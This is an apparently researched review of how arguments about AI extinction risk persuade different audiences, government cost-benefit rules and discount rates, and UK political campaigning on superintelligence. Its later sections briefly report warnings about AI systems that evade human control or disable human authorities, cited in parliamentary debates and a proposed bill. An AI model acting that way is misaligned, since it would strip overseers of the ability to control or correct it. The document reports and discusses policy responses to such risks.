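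People already active in effective altruism have mostly heard the case for longtermism, so their views show what committed members believe, not how newcomers react. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 250 active members, of whom about 45% disagreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus and only 25% agreed. Respondents were split over whether the movement's shift towards longtermism had been good, with slightly more against than for, and they rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. They also expected other members to be much keener on longtermism than the survey found.

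A researcher at Rethink Priorities, which runs a larger regular survey of the movement, disagreed. Rethink had asked members whether impact on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. Answers leaned towards agreement but clustered at both ends, which suggests two camps rather than general indifference. Highly engaged members were more likely to favour longtermist causes. In one of Rethink's surveys, 47% of them gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% only to causes that help people or animals soon. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26% and 31%.

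Much of the conflict comes from wording. AE Studio asked how "promising" each cause was, and someone could call a small new cause promising without wanting to give it more money than an established one. Members could also support longtermist causes while thinking the movement should have no primary focus, or that its leaders had handled the shift badly. AE Studio accepted that Rethink's larger sample and more precise question were a better guide to what members prioritise.

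Rethink's results are therefore the better evidence, but "longtermist cause" is only a label for work such as AI safety and preventing pandemics, which people can support for reasons other than longtermism. In Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, which covers surveys from 2015 to 2024, AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the surveys first included them. Members' agreement with longtermism, though, fell slightly between 2022 and 2024. So concern about AI can grow among effective altruists even when support for longtermism doesn't, as Nanda's case suggested. Members' engagement with the community is by far the strongest predictor of their priorities, but we can't tell from the surveys whether involvement turns people towards these causes or whether people who already favour them stay longer.

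### Religious and conservative audiences

In AE Studio's survey, only two of roughly 250 effective altruists and four of about 125 alignment researchers called themselves conservative. Advocates seldom meet conservatives, so much of what they believe about conservative audiences is guesswork.

One guess is that people who believe in an afterlife find death less frightening, so "you and everyone you know could die" would move them less. They may respond better to stewardship, the idea that God has entrusted the world to human care and that each generation must pass it on. If so, appeals about descendants would work better with them, and perhaps even appeals about humanity's whole future.

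The first half of this argument is doubtful. Religious people buy smoke alarms and take their children to the doctor, so belief in an afterlife doesn't remove the wish to stay alive or protect a family. The belief that God decides when human history ends may be a stronger obstacle, because it could make extinction caused by AI seem impossible. Someone who believes this could still accept that AI might kill millions of people, or that building it is an act of pride. The stewardship half is more plausible because it builds on a duty that many believers already recognise.

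MacAskill compared "We care about future generations" with "We care about the unborn" to show how subtly different phrases can draw radically different reactions. Both phrases can refer to the same people, but many Americans hear the second as a statement about abortion. It might attract some religious conservatives and would probably repel many liberals.

Some religious and conservative leaders have made or endorsed different appeals about AI. Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV described AI as a challenge to human dignity, justice and labour, which is close to the proximate-harm framing. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which mixes several framings. Their support may reassure their followers, but we can't tell from their signatures which part of the statement those followers would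 find persuasive.

The best evidence about conservative voters concerns security. In the MaxDiff test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and his coauthors attribute to a security-focused outlook. Unlike the party gap in Rethink's surveys, this is a difference in which appeals people preferred. The finding also fits the Engagious focus groups, where conservatives were unmoved by executives' warnings of catastrophe but took the attack on Hugging Face seriously. Both results suggest that conservative audiences will listen to warnings of mass harm if the danger resembles one that governments already guard against.

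But the focus groups were small, and Seismic's voters were choosing between themes, so we don't know how much the security messages changed their minds. Partisan opinion on AI is changing quickly, as YouGov's polls on extinction showed, so a party difference measured in 2024 or 2025 may already be out of date.

### The evidence by audience

| Audience | Framing | Type of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
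| Younger adults | Longtermism and extinction do less badly than among older people, but still poorly | Ratings in several surveys and one MaxDiff test | Moderate for longtermism, weak for extinction |
| People aged 65 and over | Messages about children and jobs do best | One MaxDiff test | Weak to moderate |
| Women | Messages about children do better than among men | One MaxDiff test | Weak to moderate |
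| Parents | Worried about harm to their children now; response to the descendants framing unknown | Survey of concerns | Moderate for the worry only |
| Democrats | Warmer towards every cause; preferred framing unclear | Repeated surveys | Strong for general warmth only |
| Trump voters and conservatives | Security threats and a real incident do better than executives' warnings | One MaxDiff test and small focus groups | Weak, though the two agree |
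| AI researchers | Technical arguments from other researchers do better than philosophy or fear | Interviews, a pilot with about 28 people and a small randomised test | Moderate for what they like, weak for what changes their minds |
| Technical recruits | Specific research questions may matter more than whose loss counts | Answers from 55 interviewees | Weak |
| Students | Accepting that the risk is high often doesn't make it a priority | One reported survey figure | Weak |
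| Active effective altruists | Longtermist causes do better among the most engaged | Large repeated surveys | Strong as a description, weak on what persuaded them |
| Religious people | Stewardship may work better than fear of death | Advocates' guesses and leaders' statements | Speculative |

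## Can future-generations arguments pass government cost-benefit rules?

Civil servants usually have to judge a proposal by written rules, even if a speech about extinction has moved them. Their main tool is cost-benefit analysis, in which an official adds up a policy's costs and benefits in money and supports the policy if the benefits are larger. American presidents since Ronald Reagan have ordered agencies to do this for major regulations, and courts have struck down regulations when agencies paid too little attention to the results.

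### The price of a small risk

To include deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, officials need a dollar value for preventing them. They base it on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, not on what a person is worth. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. The cut would save one of them on average, and the $11.8 million they would pay in total is the value of a statistical life.

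The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million to allow for uncertainty. American agencies mostly infer the figure from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death.

### What a century does to a billion dollars

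Officials also have to compare benefits that arrive at different times, so they apply a discount rate, which reduces the value of a benefit for each year people must wait for it. One reason for discounting is that money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere. Another is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them.

The formula is present value = benefit ÷ (1 + rate)^years. At a rate of 3%, an official divides a $1 billion benefit arriving in 10 years by 1.03¹⁰, or 1.34, and gets about $744 million. If the benefit arrives in 100 years, the official divides by 1.03¹⁰⁰, or 19.2, and gets about $52 million. At 7%, the present values are $508 million and $1.2 million.

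Warnings about the next ten years still carry weight after discounting, since a benefit ten years away loses about a quarter of its value at 3% and half at 7%. Appeals to humanity's long-term potential carry almost none. If a policy brings the same benefit every year forever, the total at 3% is worth 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 times one year's benefit, and everything after the first century makes up only 5% of that. Bostrom's argument depends on a future of a billion years, but an official using 3% would get almost the same answer if the future lasted 200. At that rate, preventing a death 500 years from now is worth about $4.50 today, even if the official values a life at $11.8 million.

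### The American rates

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, sets US discount rates in a document called Circular A-4. The 2003 version required agencies to calculate costs and benefits twice, at 3% and at 7%. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, said in its comments on a later draft that 3% represents how strongly society prefers benefits now to benefits later, and 7% the average pre-tax return on private capital. The 2003 version also let agencies add a third calculation, at a lower but positive rate, for regulations that affect later generations.

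The Biden administration replaced both rates in November 2023. The April draft had proposed 1.7%, and the final version set the rate at 2% (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). At 2%, a benefit of $1 billion in 100 years is worth $138 million today, about 2.7 times its value at 3% and 120 times its value at 7%.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 one. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a research network that follows federal environmental policy, reports in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that experts objected on legal grounds, citing the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. If OMB carried out the order, US discount rates in late 2026 are again 3% and 7%.

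### The British rates

Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, publishes its rules in the Green Book. For more than twenty years the basic rate was 3.5%, which the Treasury built from three parts:

- 0.5% because people prefer benefits sooner.
- 2% because it expected consumption per person to grow by 2% a year, and assumed that an extra pound loses value in step with that growth.
- 1% for catastrophic risk.

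Freeman and Groom (2026) point out in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* that the Treasury included existential risk in this 1%, along with individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, without saying how much each contributed. So the possibility that humanity won't survive was already one of the reasons for giving future benefits less weight.

HM Treasury lowered its discount rate from 3.5% to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that, on the grounds that future economic growth is uncertain and averaging over the possibilities gives distant benefits more weight. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a benefit 100 years away is worth 37% of its face value today at 1% and 0.8% at 5%. The average is 19%, which matches a single rate of about 1.7% rather than the 3% midpoint. Since 2018, the Treasury has also limited these calculations to 125 years, so any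 later effects are left out.

Freeman and Groom, two economists the Treasury commissioned to review the discount rate, published their findings in June 2026. They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised the weight on growth from 1 to 1.25, and subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the risk of rare economic disasters is a reason to save more. That gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%. They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice, then added 1 percentage point for the risk that projects bring the smallest benefits when the economy is doing badly. The resulting rate is 3%, falling to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75.

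According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut from 3.5% to 3% in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

Freeman and Groom also recommended a much lower rate for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that protect society against severe shocks and pay off most when times are worst. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. These projects would start at 1.5% and fall to 0.75%, but only if the Treasury granted an exception. This table shows what a benefit of 1 billion (dollars or pounds) is worth today under each set of rates:

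| Rates | Benefit in 10 years | Benefit in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version, 7% | 508 million | 1.2 million |
| US, 2003 version, 3% | 744 million | 52 million |
| US, 2023 version, 2% throughout | 820 million | 138 million |
| UK before the 2026 change | 709 million | 51 million |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | 744 million | 78 million |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 862 million | 339 million |

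Freeman and Groom did not list AI safety as social insurance, but an advocate could make a good case for including it. A task group at the IFoA, the professional body for British actuaries, takes a broad view of social insurance in *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), including flood defences and the resilience of critical infrastructure. If officials agreed that AI safety qualifies, an appeal to the safety of today's children and their children would fare far better than it does under the ordinary discount rate.

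Discounting can also reduce the value of future lives less than that of other benefits. Freeman and Groom think officials could reasonably assume that the money value of health grows by about 2% a year. If the value of preventing a death grows at that rate and officials discount at 3%, the growth offsets most of the discounting. Preventing a death in 100 years then counts for about 38% as much as preventing one now, so great-grandchildren can matter a good deal in this kind of appraisal. Preventing one in 1,000 years still counts for less than a ten-thousandth as much.

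Some of the British changes move the argument about future generations out of the calculation. Freeman and Groom want officials to drop the discount rate beyond 125 years and estimate a project's effects on wellbeing directly, because over such long periods a tiny change in the rate greatly changes the result. For projects that span generations, they want officials to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period so that people can debate fairness separately. The Treasury had already changed the Green Book in February 2026 so that officials no longer base decisions solely on measures such as the ratio of benefits to costs, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book changes to drive investment in all parts of UK*. An advocate in Britain can therefore raise the interests of distant generations in a meeting, even though those interests will barely affect the calculated result.

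### People who would never be born

Bostrom's argument would fail government cost-benefit rules even with a discount rate of zero. The value of a statistical life puts a price on preventing deaths, and people who are never born don't die, so the rules would count no benefit to them from preventing extinction.

An official could include the value of lives that extinction would prevent only by accepting Bostrom's disputed premise that those lives count. Lower discount rates therefore strengthen the descendants framing much more than the long-term-potential framing.

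### Why Shulman and Thornley leave longtermism out

Shulman and Thornley argue that advocates should use these rules rather than ask governments to change them. They start with the best-known longtermist argument, which, like Bostrom's, gives overwhelming weight to the loss of a vast number of good future lives.

They argue that this proves too much. If the loss is overwhelming, governments should accept extreme burdens on people alive today for even a tiny reduction in the risk. A government could pay scientists large salaries to stay out of any field that carries a slight danger. It could build underground colonies whose residents live permanently cut off from the world and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of cures for their diseases.

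Most people care only somewhat about whether future generations exist, so a government that used the longtermist argument to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes would lose their support. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it. They propose instead that governments count the lives of people who are alive now or soon will be, and value those lives at the prices officials already use.

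### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk is constant, it is about 1.85% per decade.

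With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each person would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. An American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, after a small allowance for people who will die of something else first. Shulman and Thornley point out that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. An advocate could use that comparison unchanged in a message to people alive today.

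They then list measures that the US government could pay for, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. The whole list would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they judge that it would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in five steps:

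1. A cut of 0.1 percentage points, multiplied by 5/9, lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million per death, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7% gives $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion.
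5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, and 80% of $646 billion is $517 billion.

Both results are higher than the $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley also repeat the calculation with assumptions they find more realistic. They raise the risk reduction to 0.5 percentage points and the value of a life to $11.8 million, and they lower the discount rate to 3%. The benefit is then about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

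The choice of discount rate hardly matters for this argument. At 2% instead of 7%, the $646 billion would be about 60% higher, whereas a benefit 100 years away would be 120 times as large. An advocate can therefore ignore the dispute over Circular A-4 when arguing from deaths in the next decade, but not when arguing from the next century.

The reduction of 0.1 percentage points matters far more, and it is a judgement. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ in everything we are unsure about, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is about a twentieth of the total risk they estimate for the decade, so it doesn't seem unreasonable. But if the true figure were 0.06 percentage points, the benefits would fall just short of the costs on their cautious assumptions. The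 plan also fails if officials value each year of healthy life at $50,000, a threshold American health researchers often cite. Shulman and Thornley reply that this number is out of date and has no real justification. Updating it for inflation and economic growth gives more than $100,000, enough for the plan to pass.

Very little of the $400 billion is for AI. The items they list total about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. By their method, $10 billion is worth spending if it cuts the chance of a global catastrophe in the decade by more than about 1 in 65,000. Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously should think that possible, so the test is much easier to pass for AI safety research than for the plan as a whole.

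The evidence is weaker for AI than for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic spending without any forecast of human extinction. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has seen roughly one pandemic that bad per century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, so an official has to rely on forecasts such as Ord's, which multiplies a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it ends in existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three. As in Shulman's earlier calculation, Ord's figure is probably too high for this purpose because it includes catastrophes that people survive.

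### What longtermists would give up

Shulman and Thornley claim that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one run by committed longtermists. They argue that the best ways to prevent extinction are also cheap ways to save lives in the near future, and that each additional dollar soon achieves less, partly because safety measures overlap.

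They illustrate the overlap with an invented example. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratory research might halve the first probability, and monitoring wastewater might halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point. Once a government has paid for everything that passes the test, the expensive measures that longtermists would add can remove little further risk.

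This is plausible for research and monitoring, which cost little. It is less convincing for a long pause in AI development, the policy that some campaigners want most. A pause could reduce the risk a great deal and still fail the test, because delayed cures would harm people alive today, as commenters on Nanda's post calculated. Shulman and Thornley mention that very cautious regulation would be burdensome, but they don't work out whether slowing AI would pass.

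Most of what they propose is government spending, but Circular A-4 covers regulations. Agencies have to analyse the costs and benefits of a major rule, but Congress can ignore a spending programme that would easily pass a cost-benefit test.

### Altruistic willingness to pay

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis still does not justify the shelters for rebuilding civilisation that some longtermists favour, because the shelters would save few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley call such projects pure longtermist goods.

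They want governments to pay as much for these goods as citizens are willing to. People will give up money for causes that don't benefit them, such as protecting wilderness or helping strangers, and economists can measure this altruistic willingness to pay. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein have argued that officials should count it among a policy's benefits, and officials have sometimes done so. In 2010, the Justice Department argued that its rules on access to buildings would be worth the cost even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies, on average, for the sake of people who do.

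If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, a cost-benefit test could justify spending $1.65 billion a year (330 million × $5). Shulman and Thornley think that would pay for extensive shelters. In their scheme, longtermist arguments are used to raise the amount people are willing to pay. The scheme also prevents the extreme sacrifices they worry about, because the government spends only what citizens would choose to give.

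The $5 is an illustration, not a survey result. Their best evidence that people could come to care is a 2019 experiment by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, in which 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped humanity out. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Parfit's point about the surviving 1% can evidently persuade many people once it is explained. But these people were making a moral judgement and did not have to pay for anything. In the survey for MacAskill's book, support for helping future generations fell when it meant a tax rise, though for most earners that rise was hundreds of times more than $5.

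Shulman and Thornley also ask longtermists to commit to this limit, in private and in public, and not to lobby for more once governments have funded everything that passes the cost-benefit test. They fear that people will otherwise suspect longtermists of wanting to use the government to impose burdens on the living, and will shut them out of policy.

### Ord's objections

Toby Ord, whose risk estimates the paper uses, disagreed with parts of the argument in an online discussion of the paper. He denied that caring about the long-term future leads to extreme sacrifices. Someone can believe that all people matter equally, wherever they were born, without concluding that a government may force its citizens to give up nearly everything for foreigners. Likewise, someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of the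 present generation.

Ord also argued that many moral views treat ending humanity as especially bad, including some that don't depend on counting future lives. For example, a traditionalist who sees society as a partnership between generations may feel a duty not to break a chain of 10,000 generations. Ord's own recommendations are modest. In *The Precipice*, he suggested that the world raise its spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of its output, and perhaps eventually to 1%. The $400 billion plan would cost about 0.2% of American output a year for ten years.

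The authors replied that they had meant only the argument from the enormous number of future lives. They accepted that other longtermist arguments avoid the problem, but said that a government can't use those arguments to decide when to stop spending. An official needs to know how much a measure must reduce the risk for each billion dollars it costs, and can't work out that number from a duty to past generations.

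This reply seems right about officials, who must fund some proposals and reject others. But it weakens Ord's position less than it seems to, because Shulman and Thornley's cut-off is precise only about the price of a life. Whether an AI safety programme meets the cut-off depends on a guess about how much risk the programme removes.

Ord also objected that cost-benefit tests can sway officials but rarely move voters or politicians. Shulman and Thornley answered that they were proposing the test as a criterion for deciding what to fund, and that it need not be the only justification given in public. On this view, a minister could use the calculation to decide how much to spend on AI safety, then explain the decision by talking about children, national security or the human story. But somebody in office still has to want the programme, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that politicians have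 little incentive to champion protection against disasters that most voters rarely think about.

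## What moves elected politicians on AI risk?

A minister who funds protection against an AI catastrophe spends the money this year, but voters can't see the catastrophe she prevented, and another party may be in power by the time it would have happened. The best evidence on how much this weakens politicians' incentives comes from American floods and hurricanes.

### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

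Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in the 3,141 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although they estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. For every dollar of relief, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election.

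Projects that started and finished within a single term won no votes either, so the explanation is probably not just that presidents leave office before the benefits arrive. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that relief mostly consists of payments to individuals, that journalists cover rescues more than drainage works, and that nobody can see how bad a flood would have been without the defences.

The hardest problem for advocates is that voters can't tell whether a preventive law worked. Appeals to people alive today make the catastrophe seem closer, perhaps only one or two elections away. But a voter who believes AI could kill her within five years still can't tell, five years later, whether a new law saved her.

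Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about preventing disasters. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and reminded them that more spending might mean higher taxes. Asked which should come first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others.

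These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because people can want prevention without knowing who provided it. When Gilens and colleagues described a governor who had spent more on prevention, respondents favoured him, but few real voters hear about prevention work such as a reinforced levee. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who make that mistake have little reason to advertise their work on prevention, so voters rarely get the chance to reward it.

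This means advocates can help by showing politicians that the public supports prevention and by publicising what politicians do about it. This may work less well for AI than for floods, because people know what a flood is, and the polls on AI found that hardly any voters put it among their top issues.

### Doubt that the benefits will arrive

Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, studied why people are less willing to pay for policies with distant benefits. They described a reform of Social Security, the American state pension scheme, that would raise taxes and trim pensions slightly to avoid a funding crisis. Support was nearly 20 percent higher among respondents who read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years than among those who read that it would come in 40.

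Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* that impatience explained little of this gap. Respondents doubted the reform would work over such a long period and thought a later government might break the promise. The gap shrank when the researchers told people the reform would be "easy to carry out". The delay mattered only to respondents with little trust in government. A later experiment, on policies that would bring benefits only after several elections, found just a slight preference for quicker results and no effect of political trust, so the role of trust is unsettled.

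The Social Security experiment tested how people respond to delay, not whether they care about the unborn, since many respondents expected to draw the pension themselves. Still, it suggests that advocates who only describe the danger may neglect the harder half of the case, showing that the proposed law would work. Doubt is reasonable because a British law can't stop a company in another country from building a dangerous system, and the next government could repeal the law.

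Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes when the law reserved the money for a specific purpose in a trust fund. They also preferred to have local government, rather than Congress, oversee infrastructure spending. An AI regulator with its own protected budget might similarly reassure voters, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Institutions for people who can't vote

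Some governments have tried to correct for short election cycles by giving future people a representative. Wales went furthest with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies, such as councils and health boards, to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises these bodies and reviews their work but can't overrule them.

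The act's effects are hard to measure. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed, but the first minister cited its cost and environmental damage, and he might have made the same decision without the act. That year a High Court judge hearing a challenge to a school closure described the act's central duty as deliberately vague and aspirational.

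There is no clear evidence that the act has shaped policy on advanced AI. It applies to Welsh public bodies, not AI companies, and the UK government controls national security and most regulation of technology. The act could influence how a Welsh hospital chooses software, but that would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

The United Nations adopted its legally non-binding Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The declaration defines future generations as those that do not yet exist, which excludes the living grandchildren many people think of when they hear the phrase. In it, governments promised to harness new technologies and reduce their risks, but the UN's practical work on AI came from another annex, the Global Digital Compact. The compact called for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance.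 It focuses mainly on human rights and on sharing the benefits of technology between rich and poor countries.

Advocates can quote the declaration to diplomats, and the Welsh act to Welsh ministers, as promises politicians have already made, but neither gives anyone the power to stop a dangerous AI project.

### Briefing parliamentarians about extinction

The most detailed accounts of raising extinction risk with politicians come from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its staff began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024 and asked each one to sign a statement. The accounts are the campaigners' reports of their own success, and they cover only politicians who agreed to a meeting.

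García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that about one in three of the politicians she met had signed. Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. Of these, 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. More than 100 politicians had signed by then, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, whom ControlAI lists among its supporters.

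Staffers and MPs had warned her early on that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." Politicians did sign such a statement, but they could have done so while doubting that AI will kill everyone. The statement's first sentence only reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads warned about extinction in 2023. The next part says, in the signatories' own voice, that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised.

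ControlAI has described its list of signatories in two ways. In 2025 García Martínez wrote that they had acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk. The group's founder, Andrea, in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, describes a coalition of lawmakers "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat". Every politician saw the same statement, so it is unclear from the campaign whether extinction or security did more to persuade them, or whether a statement about children would have attracted more signatures.

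García Martínez advises against just saying that AI could cause extinction, because the listener asks how, and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, she shows the politician the list of people who signed the 2023 statement. This seems to conflict with AI Impacts' experiment, in which an appeal to expert opinion raised people's estimates the least. But that text showed no famous signatures, and politicians, unlike survey participants, may have to defend their position to constituents and colleagues. It is safer for them to quote a Nobel laureate than to make a frightening prediction of their own.

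Most of the objections she heard had nothing to do with future generations:

- One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"
- Some suspected company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She replied that independent scientists shared the worry, and that some employees had given up large sums in equity to speak out.
- One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any unacceptably dangerous project.
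- Others thought that a state unable to remove videos of suicide from the internet had no hope of controlling something more powerful.

Another stopped her halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up practical steps earlier. His question fits the Social Security experiment, since he seems to have accepted that the problem was real but doubted he could do anything useful.

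She noticed little difference between the parties. A politician's background mattered more, for example whether they had worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry.

### How impressive are the numbers?

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, compares the campaign with eight others. lgonza and a coauthor belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclose the conflict of interest. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after sixteen months of work by about three full-time staff. Roughly half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting, up from the one in three of a year earlier. García Martínez thinks growth sped up after the first 40 or 50 names because politicians saw colleagues they trusted on the list. AI was also in the news far more by then.

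One comparison ranks ControlAI at or near the top for speed, but that depends on what one counts. Of its 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, and about half of those were MPs (about 46, or 7% of the Commons). The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, but it had wealthy backers and a cause that many voters already supported. ControlAI started with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject. In the 2000s, Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law in three and a half years. Signing that motion committed them to less, but Parliament then passed the law.

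Pressure from voters seems to have played a small part. ControlAI's British supporters sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures only. Each signature therefore took at least 1,000 emails, compared with about two meetings, although the emails may also have helped ControlAI get meetings. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the politicians who signed had little electoral reason to do so.

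ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, who don't run departments. Official records for the same period list at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI. Some of the backbenchers who signed have taken action. In March 2026, 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

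### Which reasons do politicians repeat?

Politicians have occasionally appealed to humanity's long-term potential. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the United Nations in 2021 that a mammal species typically lasts about a million years and that humanity, by that measure, is a teenager. He quoted Toby Ord, but his subject was climate change, and later British statements about AI sound quite different.

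In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, quoted the experts' sentence about extinction and immediately added that people didn't need to lose sleep over it. His warnings about terrorists using AI to build weapons were more concrete. When he hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park the following week, he said that AI would transform the futures of our children and grandchildren, and that we owed it to them to develop it safely. This is a mild form of the descendants framing, because it doesn't suggest the children might die.

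Security was prominent when the House of Lords debated the subject in January 2026. Lord Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with his speech, as did Lord Hunt, who asked for an international moratorium in a debate three weeks later (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Some of the wording in these debates may therefore have come from the campaigners.

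In the first debate, Baroness Foster also raised the effect of chatbots on children's wellbeing. Baroness Cass, whose speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), shared the concern but said she was "even more worried" about superintelligence. Worrying about one of these risks didn't stop her from worrying about the other, which is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding about the public.

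Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wrote in July 2026 that the threat from superintelligence "must be treated as a national security priority". In September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can disable or get round human authorities. A court could apply that definition without deciding whether humanity will go extinct. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and calling superintelligence a "national and international security threat".

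The government refused, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without its support. Another Labour MP, Darren Jones, avoided the question of how likely a catastrophe is. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes his argument that governments must step in whether or not the companies' warnings are genuine.

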